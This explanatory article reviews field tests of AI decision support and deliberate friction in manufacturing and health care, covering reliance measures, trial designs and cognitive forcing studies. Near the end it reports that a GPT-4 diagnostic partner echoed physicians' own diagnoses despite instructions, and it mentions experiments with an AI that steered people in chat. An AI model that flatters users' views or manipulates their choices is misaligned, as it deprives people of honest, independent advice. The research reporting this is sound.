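# Human-AI Collaboration in Manufacturing and Health Care: Field Tests of Decision Support and Friction

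## What decision support and friction are, and how they are tested

Decision support is software that advises a person who makes the final decision. Factories and clinics both use it. In an electronics factory, an inspector might see an image of a finished product beside a score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless), then approve or reject the product. Workers at Siemens used a score of this kind in an experiment that Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) describe in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. In a clinic, a doctor who types a prescription into the electronic patient record might see a warning that the drug may be dangerous in combination with one the patient already takes. The doctor then changes the prescription or lets it stand.

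Some warnings come from fixed rules written by a programmer. AI systems learn patterns from past cases, so they can score things for which nobody could write a rule, such as the look of a bad solder joint, but it is harder to see why a particular score is low. Industry uses AI for more than inspection. *Artificial Intelligence and Operations* (Dai and Swaminathan, 2026) also lists machine maintenance, production scheduling and the choice of suppliers.

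Adherence is the share of recommendations that people follow, fully or in part. An override is a person's decision to act against the AI's recommendation. Neither is good or bad in itself, because the advice may be wrong. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means following wrong AI advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines both terms this way for individual decisions.

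Other researchers define over-reliance and under-reliance differently, which matters when comparing results. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) use totals, so a person under-relies if they follow a smaller share of the advice than the AI gets right. By that standard, someone who follows seven in ten recommendations from an AI that is right seven times in ten neither over-relies nor under-relies, even if all three recommendations they overrode were correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) judges single decisions more strictly, counting over-reliance only when the person first gave the right answer, then saw wrong advice and switched. An inspector who would have passed the cracked part anyway is not counted. This strict version requires a record of the person's first answer, which few workplaces keep, while the decision-by-decision version requires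 only the advice, the decision and the correct answer.

All of these are measures of behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a chat interface with a dashboard for industrial tasks, instead asked participants how willing they would be to rely on the system in later tasks. Stated willingness is useful to know, but it differs from adherence because, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, a person short of time may follow advice they do not trust.

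### Friction, wanted and unwanted

Friction is a step added on purpose to slow or interrupt a person before they accept or ignore AI advice. The software may hide its score until the inspector has recorded a verdict, or keep a warning open until the doctor has acknowledged it. The simplest kind is a wait. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice, and the screen held them on each car for at least 20 seconds. Everyone had the same wait, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped. Friction is meant to help people catch more wrong advice by making them stop and look, but it also delays people when the advice is right and may lead them to abandon a good decision.

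Slow software, an extra window or a second password also delay people, but are not meant to improve their decisions. Ünal, Okasha and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*, describe a case at Silverline, a kitchen-appliance factory in Turkey. A robot arm moves a camera over cooker hoods, the AI marks suspected defects, and an operator accepts or rejects the product. At first the operator had to start each program by hand, in the right order, which took time and caused errors without helping anyone judge defects. The developers replaced this procedure with one start/stop button.

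Clinicians may also have to take steps before they receive any advice. At the Kenyan clinics in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, they had to press a button in the patient record and choose one of four prompts before the AI returned anything. These steps are not friction in the sense used here, but a busy clinician can skip them and never see the advice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, warn that a trial result of "no difference" may mean only that the tool delivered useful advice in an unhelpful way.

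### The accuracy of person and AI together

For a yes-or-no task, such as approve or reject, three numbers fix how often the final decision is right:

joint accuracy = a × f + (1 − a) × o

Here a is the AI's accuracy, f the share of right advice that the person follows, and o the share of wrong advice that the person overrides. The formula restates an identity that Schoeffer and colleagues set out, in which a final decision is right if the person either followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. It holds only when there are two options, such as "approve" and "reject", because rejecting the wrong one then means choosing the right one. With more options this can fail, since a doctor who rejects a wrong dose can still pick another wrong dose.

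In a hypothetical example, an AI checks 1,000 parts and is right about 900 of them, so a = 0.9. The inspector follows 95% of the right advice and overrides 40% of the wrong advice. That gives 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.895, or 895 correct decisions, compared with 900 for the AI alone. The inspector corrects 40 of the AI's mistakes but overrides 45 of its correct judgments.

Now the factory adds a pause, and the inspector catches 70% of the wrong advice, up from 40%. If the pause also makes the inspector more doubtful of good advice, so that f falls to 0.93, joint accuracy still rises to 0.907. If f falls to 0.90, joint accuracy is 0.88, lower than without the pause. A one-point drop in f cancels a nine-point gain in o, because right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice. So the more accurate the AI, the more carefully a designer has to target friction at cases where the advice is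 likely to be wrong.

In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues chose cases so that the AI was right on exactly 75% of them. Participants who saw only the overall recommendation followed 67.8% of the right advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice, for a joint accuracy of 61.8%. Others saw a fuller display, with separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data and an explanation for each. They followed 77.4% of the right advice and overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice, which raised joint accuracy to 66.9%. The increase came mostly from agreeing with the AI more often, not from judging its advice better, and both groups still did worse than the AI by itself. The participants were members of the public working online, so the results are weak evidence of how an experienced inspector would do.

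The formula counts every mistake the same, although shipping a cracked brake part is far worse than scrapping a good one. Its three numbers are also not independent. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied too much on a very accurate AI and too little on a weaker one, so a factory that installs a better model should expect f and o to change too.

### Kinds of test

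In a simulation, people work on staged cases, sometimes with advice that the researchers wrote. Researchers can plant as many errors as they need for a good estimate of o. In real work there are often too few, since an AI that errs on 2% of parts gives an inspector only ten wrong recommendations in a batch of 500. Simulations are less realistic, though, because no patient is waiting for care, and people who meet an error every few minutes may grow more watchful than they would be at work.

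Some experiments test professionals outside live work, using real product images or patient files for which the right answer is known. In the Siemens experiment, for example, factory workers judged pictures of real products on a screen. Such a test can show whether advice changes a professional's judgement, but not whether people still look at the advice when there is a queue or what happens to the patient afterwards.

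In a before-and-after study, researchers measure live work, introduce the tool, and measure again. In Ünal and colleagues' pilot at Silverline, the time to check one unit fell from 82 to 61 seconds. They report no comparison line that kept the old method, and the new inspection cell added robots and better lighting along with the AI, so the time saved can't be attributed to the AI alone. They put the accuracy of the AI's defect detection at about 85% but give no matching figure for the inspectors before the change, so the pilot doesn't show whether more or fewer defects got through.

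A cluster-randomized trial randomly assigns whole groups, such as all patients of one clinician, to be handled with or without the tool. Both arms run over the same months, so a flu season or a new manager affects them alike. If patients were randomized individually, a doctor would carry habits from the patients treated with AI advice over to those treated without it, making the tool's effect harder to detect. Of the four designs, this is the strongest for measuring outcomes for patients or products. It is also the most expensive, because bad outcomes are often rare and a trial needs thousands of cases to detect a change in them.

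Even a randomized trial can give a wrong estimate of a tool's lasting effect if it ends too early. Wang and Baiocchi split a tool's total effect into an immediate part, which appears the first time a person uses it, and a habituation part, which comes from repeated use. Suppose an alert raises correct decisions by six percentage points on the first day, but the gain later shrinks by four points as users grow indifferent to the alert. The lasting gain is two points, but a one-hour experiment would show six. Of the 274 trials they reviewed, only 51 tested for such changes.

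The results use three statistical terms. An odds ratio divides the odds of an event in one group (cases where it happens over cases where it does not) by the odds in the other, so 1 means no difference. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For example, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a cluster-randomized trial in Kenya, reports an adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure of 0.77 with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08, which is consistent with anything from a large benefit to a slight harm. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective items rejected and the share of faultless items approved, so guessing scores 50% however rare the defects are. By plain accuracy, an inspector who approves everything scores 98% if one part in fifty is defective.

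### Many medical studies, few from factories

Medicine has far more of this research, though most of it took place outside the clinic. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of what makes AI advice help or fail, and included the 45 that had at least 30 health professionals making decisions. Of these, 26 were surveys, 17 ran in simulated laboratory settings, and two took place in real clinical work. In 12 of the 45, the researchers simulated the AI and controlled what it advised. Most of the 45 concerned diagnosis, usually from images, and only one followed clinicians over time. The minimum of 30 participants excluded many smaller studies, some of which may have been closer to daily practice.

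The clearest finding is that clinicians perform worse when the advice is wrong, as they did in nine of the ten studies that examined this. In ten of eleven studies, clinicians' attitudes to AI before the test predicted how readily they accepted its recommendations. None of those studies checked whether attitudes affected the accuracy of the decisions.

Studies disagree on whether AI advice helps experts or non-experts more. Nine found that it helped both about equally, six that it helped non-experts more, and two that it helped experts more. Jackson and colleagues offer the sensible explanation that experts tend to trust the AI less, so they reject more of its good advice (a lower f in the formula) but also more of its bad advice (a higher o). Whether this helps them depends on how good the AI is. A novice who would often be wrong alone has more to gain from following the AI.

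Explanations of the AI's reasoning had similarly mixed effects. Of 13 studies that measured performance, five found an improvement, six no effect and two a loss. Explanations made clinicians more likely to accept right advice in some studies and wrong advice in three. In one study, clinicians agreed more often with advice phrased as an instruction than with neutral information. In another, time limits worsened diagnosis when clinicians worked alone, and AI advice made up the loss. Only five of the 45 studies measured attitudes, actions and performance together. For the rest, it is often impossible to say why a tool worked or failed, because f and o cannot be determined from accuracy alone.

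The wider count by Wang and Baiocchi covers trials published between January 2023 and June 2026. It was a rapid review in which an AI tool did the search and screening and one person checked the data. Of the 274 trials, 149 were in medicine. Across all fields, 68 took place in real settings. Only 11 trials randomized groups of decision-makers, such as whole clinics, but that figure understates the number of cluster-randomized trials in the medical sense, because the review puts trials that randomize single clinicians, each with many patients, in another category. Manufacturing has no category. The review would probably have classed a factory trial under business operations, and it excluded experiments like the one at Siemens, which compared two forms of AI advice without an unassisted group. Factory trials may therefore exist, though the review did not find enough of them to give them their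 own category.

The gap has several likely causes. Medicine already had the habits and institutions of the drug trial, including ethics committees and public registries, and researchers could apply them to software. A plant with a single inspection line has nothing to randomize between. Firms also have little reason to share their results with competitors, especially failures. Ünal and colleagues observe that the practical problems of installing AI and robots on a real line usually stay in internal reports, while most publications report how an algorithm performs under controlled conditions. Dai and Swaminathan treat override policies as a research topic in their own field and note that companies using AI in real supply chains have had mixed results.

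Much of the published work from industry describes prototypes. *Look* (2025) presents WIRKsam, a project that covers twelve workplace uses of AI and tests prototypes in a "living lab", a setting close to real work. One of the twelve concerns metal filter meshes for cars. Workers now inspect every mesh by hand. A prototype can show whether inspectors can work with the software. To learn whether the AI reduces the number of faulty filters that reach customers, someone would have to count them on the running line, with and without the AI.

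## Choosing which decision to support

A hospital or factory makes far more decisions than anyone could support with software, and for many of them advice would change nothing that matters. A rough formula shows why. If a tool advises on 1,000 cases, the number of bad outcomes it prevents is about

prevented = 1,000 × m × c × r

Here m is the share of cases in which people now make a mistake or miss a step, c is the share of those mistakes that the advice corrects, and r is how much each correction lowers the chance of a bad outcome. A small m means there is little room for improvement. A small r means that nobody has a good remedy, or that the correction comes too late for the remedy to work. A more accurate AI mainly raises c. The formula overstates the tool's benefit because it ignores cases where wrong advice turns a good decision into a bad one.

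In the studies below, results improved where people had a known remedy, time to apply it and room to do better. This is an interpretation of a few successes, since none of the studies compared one kind of decision with another. In the Kenyan trial, AI advised on primary care in general, and the result for treatment failure was compatible with no effect. That gives some reason to ask what the successes had in common.

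### A known remedy

An ischaemic stroke happens when a clot blocks the blood supply to part of the brain. Survivors have a higher risk of another stroke. Drugs can lower that risk, but the right drug depends on the cause. Doctors usually prescribe an anticoagulant if the clot formed in the heart, and an antiplatelet drug such as aspirin if it came from a narrowed artery. A doctor who misidentifies the cause may leave the patient on the wrong drug for months.

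*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a cluster-randomized trial of decision support for stroke care at 77 Chinese hospitals. Doctors at 38 hospitals received software that analysed brain images, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended evidence-based treatments. The other 39 hospitals gave their usual care. Between January 2021 and June 2023, the trial enrolled 21,603 patients who had reached hospital within seven days of their first symptoms.

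The main outcome was a new vascular event within three months, meaning another stroke, a heart attack or death from a vascular cause. It happened to 416 of 10,549 patients (3.9%) under usual care and 320 of 11,054 (2.9%) in the hospitals with the software. After adjustment, the event rate was 26% lower with the software (95% confidence interval 7% to 42%). The number needed to treat, which is how many patients must receive the intervention to prevent one event, is 1 divided by the difference in risk. The raw counts give 95. An analysis that compared whole hospitals estimated the difference at 0.4 to 2 percentage points, so the true number could be anywhere from 50 to 250. By 12 months, 5.5% of patients under usual care had had an event, compared with 4.0% in the hospitals with the software, or one event prevented for every 68 patients.

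Disability and deaths from all causes did not differ significantly at three, six or 12 months. Bleeding did not differ significantly either, which is reassuring because drugs that prevent clots can cause it. When the team first presented the trial at a conference in 2025, NeuroNews ran the headline *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality*, but the BMJ paper supports only the claim about vascular events.

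How the software achieved this is less clear. The trial also tracked the share of recommended care steps that patients received, which rose only from 89.8% to 91.4%. Each patient qualified for between seven and eight steps, so this is about 12 extra steps per 100 patients. Even if each extra step went to a different patient and removed that patient's whole 3.9% risk, events would fall by only about half a percentage point, but the trial found a fall of one point. Perhaps the missed steps were concentrated in the patients at highest risk, or the true effect is near the low end of its interval. The software may also have improved something that the measure does not capture, such as matching the drug to the cause.

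Physicians who rated the paper for a McMaster University evidence service raised several objections. One found it slightly anomalous that vascular events fell while disability did not. Another rater noted that the system was meant to prevent the next stroke, not to treat the first. This is a good explanation, because disability after a stroke depends heavily on damage already done. Even if half of the roughly ten events prevented per 1,000 patients would have caused disability, the disability rate would fall by only half a percentage point, which is hard to detect.

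Several raters doubted that the result would carry over to other countries, since advice should help most where doctors often depart from guidelines or differ widely in their care. The trial team's claim in a BMJ Group press release is not much broader, calling the system promising "particularly for resource constrained regions". Another rater could not tell how much of the advice went to emergency doctors and how much to the stroke ward, and thought that remote emergency departments without specialists might benefit similarly.

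The researchers caution that they randomized hospitals rather than patients, so differences in local practice and later outpatient care may have affected the result. Doctors in the intervention hospitals also received training, and *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (Wang, 2023) describes the trial as "open-label" and "multifaceted", meaning that staff knew which arm they were in and the intervention had several parts. The trial tested these parts together, so it is not known how much the AI image analysis contributed. A technology company, Beijing Ande Yizhi, was among the funders. Even so, this is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the team randomized many hospitals and measured strokes and heart attacks as well as the care recorded.

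### Room for improvement

The Chinese hospitals already delivered nine in ten of the recommended steps, so they had little room to improve on that measure. A factory can often see how much room it has to improve before it buys anything by checking how much quality varies between batches. If some batches come out far better than others made to the same design on the same equipment, the cause may be something the factory can control.

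The best-documented factory case is some years old. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, published online in December 2021, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) worked with Hitachi ABB Power Grids at a plant in Lenzburg, Switzerland, that makes transistor chips for power equipment. Each chip goes through 200 process steps and is tested electrically only at the end, so a bad result doesn't show which step caused it. The company supplied records of 1,197 batches, about 1.8 million chips, with 3,614 measurements per batch. It rescaled the yields (the share of chips that pass) to keep the true values confidential, giving the worst batch 0 and the best 100. The average was 82.1, and about one batch in ten fell below 65.

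The researchers first trained a model to predict a batch's yield from its measurements. They then used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Here the payoff is the predicted yield and the players are the measurements:

predicted yield = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₃₆₁₄

Each φ is the number of points that one measurement adds to or subtracts from the prediction for that batch. In principle, the calculation compares the prediction with and without that measurement for every possible combination of the others, then takes a weighted average of the differences. In a hypothetical batch predicted at 70 when the average is 82, the 12-point shortfall might consist of −9 for a gas pressure, −4 for a layer's thickness and +1 for everything else.

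To rank the process steps, the researchers averaged the absolute value of each measurement's φ over the batches in the training data, then added up the averages within each step. They used absolute values because a measurement that adds five points to one batch and subtracts five from another would otherwise average to zero, even though it drives variation. Of the 200 steps, 159 scored below 0.1. An implantation step, which shoots impurities into the silicon, scored highest, at 4.18, followed by an etching step at 2.30. Ordinary correlation would have missed most of these effects, since only one of the 3,614 measurements had a correlation with yield above 0.25.

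The ranking showed where to look, and the engineers worked out what could be done there. They could not set the measurements in these two steps directly, but they suspected that the values depended on which machine did the work. So the candidate actions became a choice among three implantation machines and four etching machines. The researchers averaged the Shapley values for each machine, and one in each step came out clearly better than most of its alternatives. The company then tested both recommended machines against the machines with the worst scores, on one new batch of 24 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut). Each combination processed six wafers, and the rest of the production was identical. The rescaled yields were:

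| | Worst etching machine | Recommended etching machine |
|---|---|---|
| Worst implantation machine | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| Recommended implantation machine | 50.6 | 86.0 |

Nearly all the gain came from the etching machine. Production experts at the plant later pointed out that the loading mechanism on one type of etching machine scratched the wafers, and that the two poor implantation machines tended to shed particles.

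The paper's headline result, a 21.7% cut in yield loss, comes from comparing the six wafers that received both recommended machines with the historical average of all batches, not from this table. Those wafers scored 86.0 on the rescaled measure, against an average of 82.1, but about half of all past batches scored above 85.5, so an ordinary batch could have produced the same cut. The comparison within the batch is much more convincing, because a gap of more than 47 points between wafers made side by side is unlikely to be due to chance. But it compares the best machines with the worst, which overstates what the plant would gain over its usual mix. Senoner and colleagues call the batch random but don't mention randomly assigning wafers to the four groups. They also had no group of engineers looking for the fault without the model, so the experiment shows that the recommended machines were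 better but doesn't show that engineers choose better with this kind of advice.

Hitachi ABB then applied the method to a different chip whose low yield nobody had understood. Using the model, engineers identified two etching steps that the company's usual tools had missed, and they made a change in each. Yield loss in July and August 2020 was 51.3% lower than from February to June. However, this before-and-after comparison took place in live production with no comparison line, and the company had picked the product because it was doing badly. Products chosen at a low point often recover somewhat by themselves, although halving yield loss within two months of the change would be a large recovery.

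The model can recommend only what the plant has already tried, so room for improvement doesn't help if the records don't show it. Senoner and colleagues give the example of an oven that always runs at the wrong temperature. Every batch suffers, but no model could detect the temperature's effect because it never varies. They suggest deliberate experiments for such cases, and they expect the method to do worse where much of the work is manual and few sensors record it.

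### Time to act

An engineer can spend weeks deciding which machine to prefer, but a hospital patient whose breathing is failing may have only hours. Even a correct warning helps only if someone reads it in time. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a hospital system in New Jersey, addressed this by changing who received the warning. It uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a score in its electronic record based on vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and, when a patient reaches the highest-risk category, automatically notifies the rapid response team, the critical care specialists who come to the bedside when a patient gets worse.

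Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* describes how a committee at the flagship hospital first adjusted the alerts because they were oversensitive and set the top category at 60 points or more. The committee also decided to alert the response team instead of the usual choice, the patient's own doctor or nurse. According to HIT Consultant (2026), a trade publication, the team received notifications on their mobile devices because busy nurses and doctors miss a number that changes on a desktop screen. The specialists still decided what the patient needed.

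The evaluation covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Mortality fell from 23.1% before the change to 18.6% after it. The share of hospital stays with a call to the response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjustment for severity of illness, the odds of death were 18% lower. The unadjusted percentages imply a 24% fall in the odds, so part of the improvement came from patients being less ill at the start. The adjustment could remove only the differences that the hospitals had recorded.

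The study's before-and-after design cannot prove that the alerts caused the reduction, although HIT Consultant wrote that the study "proved" it. Other changes may have lowered deaths too. The hospitals also trained their staff and added alerts to the patient record, and the hospital system was in the final stages of moving to Epic's software when the work began. The death rates also cover only high-risk patients. If nurses take vital signs more often after the training, they may find more patients who briefly count as high-risk but would have recovered anyway. Including those patients would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved no one.

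The extra calls to the team also seem to explain only part of the fall in deaths. Per 1,000 high-risk stays, about 120 more included a call, and the adjusted result corresponds to roughly 33 fewer deaths. At the old death rate, about 28 of those 120 patients would have died, so even preventing all 28 deaths would not quite account for the fall, unless the added calls went to patients who were sicker than average. Earlier calls for patients whom the team would have seen anyway may also have helped. The researchers attribute the benefit to training, awareness, alerts and automatic calls together, rather than to the score alone. The senior author, Stephen O'Mahony, said it was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm".

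Studies with better comparisons support the general idea. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* examined the same Epic score among 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. Its regression discontinuity design compared patients just above and just below an alert threshold, who were nearly alike except that only those above it triggered the alert. Differences in their later outcomes can therefore show the alert's effect, at least for patients near the threshold. The alert, combined with an agreed routine for nurses and doctors to follow together, was associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in a combined outcome of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. This study counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, whereas in New Jersey it was the remedy, so anyone comparing early-warning tools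 has to check how each study counts these calls.

NEJM Journal Watch reports a cluster-randomized trial of a different early-warning system, which used what nurses wrote in the record. The trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In the units with the system, 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

An early warning can also help without naming the remedy. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a randomized trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients, software read heart tracings and warned physicians which patients were at high risk of dying. Significantly fewer patients in the alert group died within 90 days. The physicians had to work out for themselves what was wrong and what to do about it. That can work in a hospital, where skilled staff and many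 treatments are close by, but it would probably work less well in a place that has neither.

### A checklist for choosing a decision

- **Does a remedy exist, and does it depend on the decision?** In GOLDEN BRIDGE II, doctors already had drugs that prevent a second stroke, and the software helped them identify the cause and choose the treatment.
- **Will the outcome you plan to measure respond to that remedy?** The stroke software reduced new vascular events but not disability, much of which the first stroke had already caused.
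- **Do results vary, and do your records show where?** Hitachi ABB's batches differed widely and the data identified the machine behind each one. A fault that affects every batch equally would have stayed hidden.
- **Can the person who gets the advice act on it in time?** RWJBarnabas sent its warnings to a team whose job is to go to the bedside. It also needed enough staff to answer calls in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%.
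- **Can you keep a comparison running?** Hitachi ABB split a single batch and learned more from 24 wafers about what its machines did than a before-and-after comparison could have shown. RWJBarnabas had no hospitals without the alerts over the same months, so it can't separate their effect from everything else that changed.

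## Deciding whether the person or the AI judges first

Once a hospital or factory has chosen a decision to support, it has to settle when the AI's opinion appears. Radiologists who see the AI's verdict before they study a scan may look for whatever confirms it. Those who have already written their report may be reluctant to change it. Four arrangements are common:

- AI first: the software shows its advice along with the case, and the person considers both before deciding. The operators at Silverline and the workers in the Siemens experiment did it this way.
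- Judging first: the person records a decision, the software then shows its advice, and the person keeps the decision or changes it.
- Separate judgement: the person and the AI each assess the case without seeing the other's answer. If the answers differ, a colleague or a panel settles the case.
- Sorting: the AI scores every case before anyone looks at it, and the score determines how many people examine the case. The software may also stay in the background and show a message only when a person passes something that it scored as highly suspicious.

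Judging first is a form of friction, because it takes time even when the person and the AI agree. In return, it leaves a record of what people would have decided alone. For a yes-or-no task, that record shows where the final accuracy comes from:

final accuracy = h + g × s − b × t

Here h is the person's accuracy before seeing the advice. In a share g of all cases the person is wrong and the AI is right, and s is the share of those cases in which the person switches to the right answer. In a share b of all cases the person is right and the AI is wrong, and t is the share of those cases in which the person gives up the right answer. The formula assumes that nobody switches when the person and the AI agree.

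Suppose an inspector judges 1,000 parts before seeing the AI's answers and gets 850 right, while the AI gets 900 right. The AI is right on 110 of the inspector's 150 mistakes, and the inspector is right on 60 of the AI's 100 mistakes. Only these 170 disagreements need a second look. If the inspector switches to the AI's answer in 70% of the 110 cases and 30% of the 60, the inspector ends up with 850 + 77 − 18 = 909 right, more than the AI. An inspector who always switches gets 900 right, and one who switches in only 30% and 10% of these cases gets 877. Judging first therefore helps if people can tell the AI's good objections from its bad ones.

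### Cognitive forcing

Having the person judge first is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick, habitual thinking. Medicine used such steps before it had AI advice, including checklists, diagnostic time-outs and the rule that a doctor must explicitly exclude one alternative diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They argued that people rarely weigh each recommendation and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is. In their view, adding an explanation does little good because few people examine it.

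To test this, they showed 199 online participants photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants worked without it, and others saw its advice and an explanation immediately. The rest used one of three forcing designs. In one they had to click a button to see the advice, in another they judged first and could revise after seeing the advice, and in the third they waited 30 seconds while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. Each participant tried two designs, drawn at random. The table gives the share of right answers on which ingredient to remove.

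| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Wrong advice did great damage, and forcing undid a little under half of it. Participants followed the wrong advice 64% of the time when they saw it immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing design. But accuracy over all meals barely changed, so forcing must also have reduced accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67% on those meals. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also interprets the experiment as showing that forcing reduced reliance on correct advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no evidence that judging first works better than a simple wait.

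Buçinca and colleagues also report that participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, participants gave the forcing designs 3.62 and the immediate advice 3.78. Neither this difference nor the difference in trust was significant, though participants did find the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64). The remaining evidence is a correlation. People who liked and trusted their system more did worse when its advice was wrong, perhaps because they rely on any AI, whatever the design. Either way, a satisfaction survey is a poor guide to whether a forcing step works.

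Forcing also seemed to give more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition". When the AI was wrong, participants high in this trait got the whole task right 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it. The others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. On the easier half of the task, choosing what to remove, both groups gained about equally.

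In a more serious setting, Shrika Vejandla and colleagues tested three cognitive forcing designs with 373 participants, who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with help from a biased AI (*Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition*, *Scientific Reports*, 2026). According to the summary by Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues in *AI Watchdog* (2026), none of the designs reduced the bias that the AI introduced, and the failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition.

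A difference between the two tasks may explain the conflict. In the meal experiment, the AI overlooked an ingredient that was visible on the plate, so anyone who looked again could catch the error. A person judging whether a stranger will become violent has no such fact to check, and more thought may only produce more reasons to agree with the AI. If this is right, forcing should work better for finding a visible crack than for forecasting when a bearing will fail.

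In psychiatric emergencies, rewording the AI's advice may help more than changing who judges first. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between sending medical help and sending the police. A biased AI that told them what to do made both groups call the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI only flagged features of the case, their choices were as unbiased as without it.

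More forcing isn't necessarily better, either. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, and adding a second set of questions did not help further, though participants thought the second set more helpful. Poonsiriwong and colleagues warned people during a chat that an AI was steering them. Those people followed 53.7% of its recommendations, compared with 71.7% without a warning. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the result without a warning.

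### Which order suits physicians

Professionals who judge first may defend their answer whatever the AI advises. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) tested this with 50 US physicians in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*. The physicians watched a video of an actor with chest pain and answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment. They then saw advice from GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and could revise their answers. The researchers had prepared the advice for two of the questions, and the physicians chatted with the model themselves for the other two.

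The physicians changed their answers, mostly for the better. The average score rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a black female patient. The gain was almost the same in both groups, so the advice did not widen the gap between them. However, the researchers randomized which patient each physician saw and gave every physician the advice. No group reconsidered its answers without it, so part of the gain may come from having a second look. All the answers also concern a single case.

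Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders directly. They gave 70 US physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians entered the case and could read the AI's analysis before writing their own. In the other group, 43 physicians answered using their usual reference works, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The system returned its own analysis and a comparison with theirs, and the physicians had to keep or revise their answers. This workflow therefore combined judging first with a kind of reconciliation.

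Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave the AI-first physicians 85% on average and the judging-first physicians 82%. Without AI the score was 75%. The AI alone scored 87% to 90%, depending on the calculation. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two orders ran from 1.7 points in favour of judging first to 7.6 points in favour of AI first. The trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points, so its finding of no difference does not rule out a smaller one.

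The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score that matters most for patients. This is some reason to prefer AI first when the AI is this good, since relying on advice that is usually better than your own will usually raise your score. The result is only weak evidence about safety, because the researchers planted no errors. Even so, after seeing the advice, physicians in the judging-first group worsened their diagnosis and next steps in 12 of 146 cases, though they improved them in 52. The 75% figure without AI also comes from this group's first answers, so the same doubt about a second look applies.

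The trial also revealed a problem specific to chatbots: the AI may lean towards the person's opinion. The AI had been instructed to ignore the physician's answers when forming its own opinion, but it had already received them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases where the physician judged first, compared with 3% of cases where the AI went first. Because a second opinion adds little if it repeats the first, the obvious remedy is to have the software analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, and to reveal the result afterwards.

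In an earlier trial with the same cases, physicians with ordinary access to GPT-4 did not score significantly higher than those without it. Everett and colleagues credit the workflow for the improvement over that result. But 32% of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% of those in the later trial, so practice with chatbots could account for some of the improvement.

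### Deliberately flawed advice

To measure over-reliance properly, researchers have to supply wrong advice on purpose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got unaltered recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

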